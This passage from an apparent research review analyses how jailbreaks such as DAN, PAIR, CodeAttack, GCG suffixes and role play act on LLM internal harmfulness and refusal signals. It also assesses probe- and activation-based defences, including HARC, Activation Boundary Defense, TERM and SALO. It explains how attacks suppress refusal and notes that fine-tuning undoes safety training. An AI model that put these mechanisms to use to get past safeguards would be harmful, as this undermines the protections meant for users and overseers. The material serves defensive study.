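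A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly elicits refusal words, whose meaning depends on the context. They expected that a model free to choose its own wording would sometimes decline and sometimes give an answer amounting to "No". The direction may therefore partly represent negative words. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) adapts the task to attention heads, to separate those involved in recognising harm from those involved in refusing.

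The same post reports that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A detector built on one harmfulness direction may therefore miss some kinds of harm.

### Requests that the model recognises and answers

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts by which reference cluster their states were closer to. Refusal scores were generally low, but harmfulness scores stayed high for some prompts. The researchers used this signal to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by its harmfulness cluster. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. Qwen2's internal states therefore still marked about three quarters of these prompts as harmful, even though the model answered them. The harmfulness signal also changed little when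 the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

Role play gives a more detailed example. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format. They subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful one, first for plain requests, giving a vector $r$, and then for the same requests inside a role-play prompt, giving $\delta$. The share of the original contrast that survives is

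$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

If $r = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = (3, 1.5)$, then $\rho = 15/25 = 0.6$. In the late layers of three models, when role play ended refusals, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, $\rho$ over the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. In two of the models, the plain requests came with a system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so role play was not the only change. The third, Gemma 2 9B, showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

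Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the weakened contrast matters. When they added the missing part, $r - \delta$, to the states that introduce the reply, refusal returned, reaching 100% in the best settings. They had computed the correction from the same requests, which probably inflates the result. Related edits also restored refusals on separate requests, but one of them raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The states that introduce the reply therefore influence whether a role-play jailbreak succeeds, which supports the fourth premise for this kind of attack, but the correction is much too indiscriminate to serve as a defence.

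### Three attacks on two axes

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for several attacks at the same two positions Zhao and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no comparable peak in the middle. However, the paper's comparison of five model families lists Qwen among those whose prompt-side directions are most entangled, which is not fully consistent with these values.

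At layer 27 of Llama, successful jailbreaks had three different signatures:

- DAN, which assigns the model a persona, left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal.
- PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewords the request, lowered the harmfulness signal below that of harmless prompts but left the refusal signal active.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, lowered both signals, so that its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

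Chua and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by suppressing one or both signals before the reply begins. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with this view, because a prompt that activates the refusal direction should get a refusal. Either that direction does not decide the outcome for these prompts, or recognition of harm affects it by another route. The signatures also differ between models. In Qwen, DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high values on both axes.

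The signals continue into the reply, where the researchers measured them using two new directions computed from states averaged over the first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction compares harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction compares refusals with harmful replies. On Llama, DAN and PAIR replies scored high on both, while CodeAttack replies scored in between. So a model's states can reflect the harmfulness of its reply even when they did not reflect the harmfulness of the prompt.

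Chua and colleagues interpret the high refusal scores as a refusal signal that comes too late to change the reply. But a direction that scores high while the model complies may not measure refusal well. They also plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are on average. In Qwen, the two reply directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so they are hardly separate measurements at that layer.

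*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) addresses the same question in diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply repeatedly instead of writing it token by token. A classifier applied to the reply positions before any words had appeared gave a median score of 0.998 when the model later complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. The classifier therefore tracks harm more than refusal. The separation is incomplete, since a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917.

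### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues used these measurements to design a training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC). Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, training reduces the loss

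$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. A persona prompt with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of $0 + 0.4$, so training would raise only its refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity. The method applies the same rule to states in the reply. It also trains the model on written refusals and penalises changes to its answers on harmless prompts. Despite the name, nothing in the formula ties one signal to the other. The model learns to raise both on the same prompts.

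The researchers tested four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasion and nested fictional scenarios. Their "attack success rate" is the average harmfulness score given by a language-model judge, rescaled from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.09 doesn't mean that 9% of attacks succeeded. XSTest and CoCoNot both test for over-refusal, and XSTest does this with harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Attack score, before → after | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
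|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

In the two smaller models, the attacks became much less effective with little or no increase in over-refusal, which is unusual. By contrast, ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful prompts lowered its attack score to 0.157 but raised XSTest refusals to 23.9%. In the two larger models, over-refusal rose on both tests, most clearly for Qwen on CoCoNot. Average scores on general ability tests changed little in all four models.

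Part of the improvement comes from the written refusals and the penalty on changed answers, without the coupling. In a separate comparison on three of the attacks, these two alone took Llama-3.1-8B from 0.492 to 0.233, and the full method took it to 0.120. About 70% of the reduction was therefore possible without using harmfulness or refusal directions, compared with about half for Qwen-2.5-7B. Coupling in the prompt alone worked as well against attacks as coupling in both the prompt and the reply, or slightly better. Adding the reply-side training mainly reduced over-refusal, though only very slightly for Llama.

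Chua and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, but they found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

### Earlier evidence from probes and attention heads

*JailbreakLens* (2024) studied seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. It trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, and in Llama-2 7B they were about 99% accurate from roughly the tenth layer on. In earlier layers, the probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe. In later layers, they still classified prompts that used nested fiction or code as safe, but they classified PAIR prompts as harmful. Prompts from GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written templates, lay near the boundary.

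The researchers interpret these readings as the model's perception of harm. But when they translated two of the three kinds of probe direction into vocabulary, they got words such as "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" and "cannot" at the other. This suggests that the probes were detecting an upcoming refusal at least as much as harm, which is what we would expect from a probe at the end of the prompt, given later work by Zhao and colleagues.

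The study also identified one attention head in Llama-2 7B that promotes words of refusal and another that promotes words of agreement. On nested-fiction prompts, the refusal head's contribution fell to about 10% of its level on plain harmful requests. On PAIR prompts, its contribution didn't fall, but the agreement head became almost as active as on harmless requests. An attack can therefore succeed by strengthening the model's tendency to answer while leaving a major source of refusal intact.

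In all five models, prompts that read as safer tended to shift these heads more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The exceptions were prompts that the model first declined and then answered, which read as more harmful than other prompts with the same shift. A single reading before the reply can miss such cases because it predicts the initial refusal but not the answer that follows.

### The disguised request and the recognised one

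Suppose a model's harmfulness and refusal signals each run from 0 to 10, and the model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 5. A plain harmful request scores 8 on both, so the model refuses.

In the first case, someone disguises the request as a programming task, and both signals fall to 1. The model answers, and a guard that blocks requests with a harmfulness signal above 5 lets this one through. Lowering the guard's threshold to 0.5 would catch it, but would also block ordinary programming questions with the same reading. Making refusal depend on the harmfulness signal doesn't help either, because that signal is so low.

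In the second case, the request sits inside a role-play prompt, and the harmfulness signal is 8 while the refusal signal is 2. The model still answers, but now the guard blocks the request. Training the model so that its refusal signal follows its harmfulness signal would also make it refuse again.

The HARC results broadly fit this division. In Llama-3.1-8B, the training reduced CodeAttack least, from 0.350 to 0.290, and CodeAttack prompts still clustered with harmless ones afterwards. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss giving almost no gradient when a state has little component along the two directions. That explanation is doubtful, since the gradient of a cosine similarity with respect to the state is largest when the two vectors are at right angles. It's more likely that what the model learned from plainly worded harmful requests did not generalise to code. If so, a defence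 against disguised requests has to change what the model represents as harmful, or examine the reply, where CodeAttack leaves a moderate signal.

A guard can also fail in the second case if it misreads the signal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a harmfulness probe scored unsafe prompts 0.97 on average when they were worded like its training data, but only 0.49 when they came from another source. Training the probe on a mixture of sources made it more sensitive, but raised its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful from 12% to 64%.

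### Do attack families sort cleanly?

If each family of attack always produced the same case, a developer could choose a defence by family. The measurements don't support this.

| Attack | Study and model | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Chua and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | High | Low |
| Role play | Chowdhury and colleagues, three models | Mostly kept at the request | Weak where the reply begins |
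| Nested fiction | *JailbreakLens*, Llama-2 7B | Safe | Refusal head mostly suppressed |
| Rewording (PAIR) | Chua and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Below harmless prompts | Active |
| Rewording (PAIR) | *JailbreakLens*, Llama-2 7B | Harmful in late layers | Refusal head unchanged |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Chua and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Low | Low |
| Code (CodeChameleon) | *JailbreakLens*, Llama-2 7B | Safe | Refusal head about half suppressed |

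Code disguises give the most consistent results, with low harmfulness readings in both studies. Persona and role-play prompts are mostly recognised as harmful, but nested fiction, also a kind of role play, registers as safe.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on PAIR. They used different models and sets of prompts, which may fully explain this, but the labels may also be responsible. If the *JailbreakLens* probe mostly detects an upcoming refusal, its "harmful" reading for PAIR matches the active refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found at the end of the prompt. Both studies would then have found a jailbreak that succeeds without moving the state to the complying side of the usual refusal measure, which would count against the third premise.

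## The decision boundary and a prompt's distance from it

Studies of refusal use the word "boundary" for three different things, so a researcher has to choose one before asking whether a jailbreak crossed it. The model's own boundary is the set of internal states from which the model refuses half the time. A probe's boundary is the surface on which a trained classifier gives its two labels equal probability. The third kind is the edge of a region fitted to enclose most of the states that example prompts produced. Only the model's own boundary determines what the model does. Researchers fit the other two to examples and hope they lie close to it.

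### How the three can disagree

Suppose a model's states have two numbers, and the model usually refuses when a state's projection onto $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ exceeds 2. A researcher's harmful prompts all produce states near $(5, 1)$ and the harmless ones states near $(0, 1)$. A probe could separate these groups by the first number alone, with its boundary at 2.5. The researcher could also draw a circle of radius 2 around $(5, 1)$ and call the inside the refusing region. All three boundaries agree on the researcher's examples, but not elsewhere:

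| State | What the model does | Probe's label | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | Refuses | Refuse | Inside |
| (9, 1) | Refuses | Refuse | Outside |
| (2, 4) | Refuses | Comply | Outside |
| (4, −1) | Complies | Refuse | Outside |

The state $(9, 1)$ falls outside the circle only because it lies further into the refusing side than the examples. The model refuses at $(2, 4)$ because of the second number, which the probe ignores. More examples of the same kind would not reveal either mistake.

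The model's own boundary is the hardest of the three to measure. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which two different replies tie as the most probable, and concludes that computing it could be impossible in practice. The refusal boundary is easier to measure because a researcher only has to sort replies into refusals and other replies. The researcher can add a direction to a prompt's state at increasing strengths and sample replies at each strength. The strength at which half the replies are refusals marks one point on the boundary. Joad and colleagues also varied the strength of their directions, but they counted refusals across many prompts, which gives an average for the set.

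*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) proposes a related score that measures how much harmlessness a reply loses per unit of change in the model's internal state. A model that already gives harmful replies scores near zero because its replies can't become much less harmless, so a low score is reassuring only for a model whose replies are harmless before the change.

### Margin

For a flat boundary with a direction $r$ of length one and a threshold $b$, the margin of a state $x$ is

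$$m(x) = r \cdot x - b$$

With $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 2$, the state $(4, 2)$ has a projection of 4 and a margin of 2. A shift of $(-3, -1)$, which has length 3.16, takes it to $(1, 1)$, where the margin is $1.4 - 2 = -0.6$, so the state has crossed to the complying side. A shift of the same length at right angles to $r$, about $(2.53, -1.90)$, leaves the margin at 2, so we can't tell from the length of a shift alone whether a jailbreak has moved a state across the boundary.

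A probe's weights rarely have length one, so its raw score has to be divided by their length to give the distance. A probe with weights $(6, 8)$ and constant $-20$ gives $(4, 2)$ a score of 20, but the weights have length 10, so the margin is still 2. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) derives the same distance for a detector of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The distance is the smallest change that would carry a state over the detector's boundary if an attacker could edit the state directly. An attacker who can only write prompts may have to move the state much further.

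If a prompt's distance from the refusal boundary is meaningful, harmless requests that models refuse should lie near it. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) places them near the border between harmless and harmful prompts, and *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that they overlap with malicious prompts in a probe's decision space. But both studies examine the border between harmful and harmless prompts, which may differ from the refusal boundary, and Zhao and colleagues found that the side such requests fell on depended on the token position at which they read the model's internal state.

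For proprietary models, outsiders can only reword prompts and check whether the model's response changes. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded prompts, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that got through. Eight rewordings per prompt could produce that figure by chance if each independently had a 5% probability of getting through. The differences between kinds of request are better evidence that prompts lie at unequal distances from the boundary. Rewording changed the outcome in over 20% of cases for requests for texts such as ransomware notes, but never for requests for executable malware.

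### Gao and colleagues' closed region

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe refusal as a closed region that jailbreaks leave. They recorded the internal states of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, at the last token of 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven methods. In two-dimensional plots, harmful and harmless states overlapped in most layers. Jailbreak states were separated from the harmful cluster starting in the lowest layers, and the shifts were largest in the low and middle layers.

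The researchers estimated the region's edge in two ways. First, they shifted the states of harmful prompts by different distances in a random direction and counted refusals. Refusals fell as the distance grew, and the researchers took the distance where refusals fell most steeply as the approximate edge. This was between 10 and 20 in layer 0 and larger in deeper layers. Second, they used a ball containing 80% of the harmful states. Fewer than 40% of jailbreak states fell inside it.

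The results of the random shifts probably reflect noise more than refusal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random shift of length 64 typically changes the projection onto any fixed direction by only about 1, so a shift long enough to cross a flat boundary also disturbs the rest of the state. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a shift of 30 led to compliance, one of 80 to a fragment of a refusal, and one of 100 to the opening of a slide presentation. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so garbled text would count as compliance. The edge may seem to move outward in later layers only because state vectors tend to lengthen as each layer adds to them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), random shifts as long as the study's deliberate ones left at least 29 of 30 refusals intact, although its shift sizes may not be comparable.

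The ball has a different weakness in that it excludes a fifth of the plain harmful states by construction, even though Vicuna refused over 99% of harmful requests before any shift. If the two sets of prompts are similar, most of the states just outside the ball must still lead to refusal.

### Where jailbreaks act

Earlier studies disagreed about whether jailbreaks take effect in low, middle or deep layers. Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples. With 100 prompts of each kind, as in *JailbreakLens*, most jailbreak states fell on the harmless side of their plot. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, about half aligned with the harmful ones. In a plot of layer 14, increasing the sample from 60 to 500 prompts of each kind moved the jailbreak states from between the harmful and harmless groups to the harmful side. The layer 14 result is a problem for their own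 account, because their main plots show jailbreak states in the middle layers closer to the harmless ones.

The method matters as well as the sample. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), one of the studies in dispute, found that t-SNE, a plotting technique, was less sensitive than simple classifiers and usually needed eight or nine layers to separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly.

Some of these studies may also be measuring different things, since the layer where a jailbreak first alters the model's state need not be the layer where that state best predicts refusal. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that in the middle and deep layers of vision-language models, jailbreaks produce larger shifts than refused prompts do. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that projections in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated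 most strongly with the model's refusal confidence at layer 42, with a coefficient of 0.835.

### Activation Boundary Defense

Gao and colleagues built a defence on their account, Activation Boundary Defense, which pulls outlying values back towards the average. In a few chosen layers, it replaces a number $x$ in the state with

$$x' = \alpha \tanh(\beta(x - \mu)) + \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's average value on harmful prompts and $\alpha$ caps how far $x'$ can lie from it. With $\mu = 0$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a value of 0.2 stays almost unchanged, while a value of 5 becomes 1.97. The formula doesn't use either estimate of the region's edge. An automated search sets the values and picks the layers.

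The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that each model refused. AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreak prompts, and DeepInception uses nested fictional scenes.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, before → after | Llama-2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| GCG | 4% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% → 44% | 98% → 100% |
| PAIR | 30% → 76% | 72% → 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% → 58% | 74% → 100% |

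The paper's headline average of over 98% matches the results for Llama-2 but not for Vicuna-7B, which averages about 76% even when the plain requests are counted. The researchers tuned the defence on requests with a GCG suffix, and on Vicuna it works much better against GCG than against the other attacks. On a larger set of 520 requests, it raised refusals of AutoDAN prompts from 2.5% to only 20.8%.

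The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Vicuna's average quality score on Just-Eval, a set of 1,000 varied instructions, went from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. A competing defence, which makes the model analyse the user's intention before answering, blocked every attack on Vicuna but lowered the score to 2.69. However, Just-Eval does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Gao and colleagues also cite the layers the search selected as evidence that low and middle layers matter most. In Llama-2 these included layers 2 and 12, but the search began with exactly those two switched on, so their selection is weak evidence.

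### What two-dimensional plots leave out

A plot can show only a few of a state's dimensions, and those may be unrelated to refusal. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to choose them, keeps the directions along which the states vary most. For example, each state might consist of 4,096 numbers. Two of them depend on the topic and have a standard deviation of 10, and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. One of the rest averages 3 when the model refuses and −3 when it complies. A flat boundary on that number would classify over 99% of states correctly, but a PCA plot would show the two topic numbers, and the refusals and compliances would overlap completely.

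The distance between two states is just as uninformative here. It would typically be about 92.7 for two states from the same group and about 92.9 for two from different groups.

The overlap in Gao and colleagues' plots therefore doesn't rule out a flat boundary. *NeuroBreak* (2025) notes that PCA and t-SNE aren't guaranteed to show safety-relevant structure, and it plots states along a probe's direction instead, which helps only if the probe is accurate. The shape of a boundary is even harder to judge by eye. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) uses a t-SNE plot to argue that its curved boundary separates states better than a flat one, but t-SNE distorts the space to keep near neighbours together, so it can make a flat boundary look curved or the reverse.

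Small samples cause the opposite error. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can almost always split 200 states into any two groups, even if the labels are random.

### Surfaces that separate prompts without controlling refusal

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on final-layer states to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources. But on HarmBench, another public test set, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests, and one on Gemma 3 27B detected none.

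The researchers also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the datasets. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

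A wrong threshold could also explain near-zero accuracy on a set of only harmful requests, even if the probe's direction is right. The bread example is harder to explain this way, because there the probe classifies a request by its form instead of its content. Either way, the probe's boundary is in the wrong place for new prompts.

A surface can separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones even in a model that has no refusal boundary. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied eight models, including three without instruction tuning and a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove refusal. They stacked each layer's states into a three-way table of prompts, token positions and state dimensions, then reduced each prompt to 20 numbers using tensor decomposition, which approximates such a table as a sum of simple patterns. Classifiers using these numbers distinguished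 jailbreak prompts from harmless ones in every model, and did so reliably from early layers.

Since the classifiers work without refusal training, they can't be finding a boundary that such training created. The jailbreak prompts were mostly personas, role play and instructions to ignore the rules, and a model may represent that style whether or not it refuses. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the prompts separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

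The study also used the classifiers as a defence, skipping any layer of the modified Llama model at which the predicted probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. The 78 include incoherent replies as well as refusals. The study did not test suffix attacks.

Even a boundary fitted to a model's own refusals may not control them. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a direction partly predicted whether a model would refuse, but adding it to the model's internal states restored at most 7% of refusals.

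### A region with several flat sides

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, replace the single boundary with a polytope, a region enclosed by several flat sides. A state counts as safe only if it satisfies every constraint

$$\phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $f$ is a transformed version of the state, and $\phi_k$ and $\xi_k$ are the learned direction and threshold of side $k$. With the constraints $f_1 \le 3$ and $f_2 \le 5$, for example, the point $(4, 2)$ violates the first and $(3, 2)$ satisfies both. If a state falls outside the region while the model is writing, the defence looks for the smallest change that brings it back.

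The researchers trained the polytope on the three most effective of eight attacks for each model and tested it on nine attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% in Ministral 8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% in Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. But under many attacks the defence made replies incoherent, particularly in Ministral, so some of the attacks may have failed because of incoherent replies rather than refusals.

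Adding sides helped up to about 20 in Llama-2 and 30 in the other two models, though many sides stayed inactive. The improvement suggests that one flat surface is not enough, at least for this method. Attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.5% of the time without the initial transformation and 1.7% with it. The transformation sets negative values to zero, so sides that are flat in the transformed space can be bent in the original space of states.

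Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary neural classifiers and used them for the same kind of steering. The classifiers were about as accurate as the polytope or more accurate (97.3% against 91.2% for one classifier on Llama-2), but steering with them protected the models less well. Accuracy at labelling states is therefore a poor guide to the effect of pushing a state across the boundary.

When the researchers used the polytope to reject requests outright, Ministral's MMLU score dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because the polytope wrongly placed many exam questions outside the safe region.

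### Nearest neighbours in a small model

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, assumes no particular shape for the boundary. Xu added learned suffixes to 800 harmful requests and ran them on Llama 3.2 1B, which refused 752 and complied with 47. Xu then averaged the model's internal states over the first eight tokens of each reply and measured the distance from that average to the five nearest examples of refusal and the five nearest of compliance. Because these states come from replies already under way, the words of the refusal or answer can themselves affect them.

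Refusals were close to one another, with an average distance of 1.3. Complying replies were about as far from one another (2.98) as from the refusals (2.91). One likely reason is that the training examples included only 33 complying replies, compared with 526 refusals, and neighbours are further away in a sparse group.

A detector based on the difference between the two distances still ranked replies well, scoring a randomly chosen complying reply above a randomly chosen refusal 96% of the time. It was less good at classifying them. Its reported accuracy of 88.3% and F1 score of 0.481 imply that it caught 13 of the 14 complying replies in the test set but also flagged 27 of the 226 refusals. Labelling every reply a refusal would have been more accurate, at 94.2%.

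Xu also steered the model towards the refusing average. This stopped 11 of the 14 harmful replies, turning nine of the 11 into refusals, and left all 50 harmless replies intact. Fourteen cases are too few to predict reliably how well this would work elsewhere.

### Attack families in several places

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven families of jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. The families spread over several regions and partly overlapped harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. If that is right, no single region holds all jailbreaks, and a boundary fitted to one family may miss another. The researchers treat the plots as qualitative evidence only. The plots show the change that one layer makes to the model's internal state, averaged over the first steps of the reply, rather than the state itself.

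Their attention measurements show more clearly how much the comparison group matters. Attention entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In many layers, it separated harmful requests almost perfectly from school mathematics problems, but in many of the same models it did little better than chance when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. A study that uses only mathematics problems as its harmless examples could find a clean boundary that mostly separates mathematics from everything else.

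Dang and colleagues' defence, also called TERM, compares attention entropy while the model writes with the level at the end of the prompt, rather than using a boundary or a fixed direction. If entropy stays high, the defence multiplies one layer's update by a factor between 1 and −1. At −1, an update of $(2, 1)$ becomes $(-2, -1)$. Reversal seems to be essential, because without negative factors 41.7% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B were blocked, close to the 38.1% blocked with no defence.

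| Model | Attacks blocked, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% → 68.4% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.6% → 95.6% | 7.8% → 7.7% |

In the first three models, the defence blocked more attacks on average than seven competing methods and had the lowest over-refusal. The gains were much smaller in the last three models. Qwen3.5-9B blocked nearly all the attacks without the defence, so these seven attack families are no longer a hard test for it. In Qwen3-14B, the defence stopped 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously worked but let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by up to 3.8 percentage points. Dang and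 colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

### Judging the second premise

The second premise, that a measurable boundary separates refusing from complying states, holds locally. For a given prompt and direction, a researcher can push the model's internal state further until the model changes its answer, and the distance required is a real property of the model. There is much less evidence that a single surface fitted to examples gives every prompt a meaningful distance from the boundary. Fitted surfaces fail on new collections of prompts, and their apparent shape depends on the harmless examples and the method used. The defences don't settle the question, because Activation Boundary Defense never uses the boundary it measures and TERM doesn't need one.

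A more direct test would start from two versions of the same request, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. A researcher could move the model's internal state in small steps between the states that the two versions produce, sample replies at each step, and check whether the refusal rate crosses 50% at the boundary of a probe trained on other prompts. Agreement across several types of attack would be good evidence that the probe's boundary matches the model's.

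## The path of internal states through layers, tokens and turns

The third premise is that successful jailbreaks move the model's state across the refusal boundary. Most of the evidence so far compares one state per prompt, usually the state at the last position. But a model computes a state at every layer and token position, for both the prompt and the reply, at each turn of a conversation. A jailbreak could leave some of these states on the refusing side and others on the complying side. The term "trajectory" can refer to the path through the layers and tokens of a prompt, over the tokens of a reply, or over the turns of a conversation, and these three paths behave differently.

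### Copying states from one prompt into another

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to look for the states within a prompt that lead to refusal. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as questions about how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They ran the harmful prompt and saved its states. Then they ran the harmless prompt, replacing the states at one token position in three neighbouring layers with the saved ones. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied states were enough to cause a refusal.

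States before the word "bomb" are identical in the two prompts, so copying them changes nothing, which is a useful check on the method. Copying the states at "bomb" itself caused refusals even in early layers, as expected, since this amounts to swapping the word. The next token, the question mark, is more informative. Copying its early-layer states had almost no effect, but the effect peaked in the middle layers. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last position.

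The pattern held across 40 pairs of prompts. In a further test with 160 pairs on Llama 3.2 3B, copying the states at the single token just after the harmful word caused refusal in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the last position. When the researchers copied the states at six tokens at once, copying at the end of the prompt worked slightly better. But the prompts were short, so the last six tokens often included the one just after the harmful word.

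Hu and colleagues conclude that the end of the prompt carries a weakened refusal signal and that detectors which read only that position are inherently insufficient. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A state copied to an early position can affect the reply through every later position. A state copied to the last position competes with the unaltered "cake" states, which later layers still read, so it could contain the whole decision and still have a smaller effect. The experiment also shows only that the copied states are sufficient for refusal, not that they are necessary, as the researchers acknowledge.

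### What a suffix cannot change

If a request occupies tokens 1 to 20 and an adversarial suffix occupies tokens 21 to 40, the suffix can't change the states at the first 20 positions, because no position can attend to later ones. So if the model forms a recognisable sign of harm just after the harmful word in the request, no suffix can remove it.

The suffix can still stop that sign from affecting the reply. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied left the states at the instruction intact but drew attention heads away from it, so those states had less influence on the end of the prompt.

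The argument doesn't cover text placed before the request, such as a persona, sample exchanges or earlier turns of a conversation. That text can change every state in the request. The argument also doesn't cover rewordings, which may contain no plainly harmful words.

### A detector that reads every position

Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, that reads the states at all token positions in about ten middle layers. It passes small filters over this grid, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and combines the strongest response of each filter into one score. They trained it on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks, and set the threshold so that 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest would be flagged.

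| Model | GCG prompts that failed with no defence | Caught by a linear probe | Caught by SALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% |

SALO caught more GCG prompts than the probe in all three models, but many of the GCG prompts were not successful jailbreaks. On Llama, only 11.7% of the prompts worked and SALO missed 14.6% of all the prompts, so judging from these figures alone, it could have missed every one that worked. The Mistral result is much stronger, because 55.4% of the prompts worked and SALO missed only 3.5% of all the prompts, so it caught at least about 94% of the successful ones.

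A filter that flags improbable text also caught all the GCG prompts, but only 0% to 67% of AutoDAN prompts, which are readable. SALO caught at least 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts in every model. The argument about suffixes can't explain that result, because AutoDAN can place text before the request.

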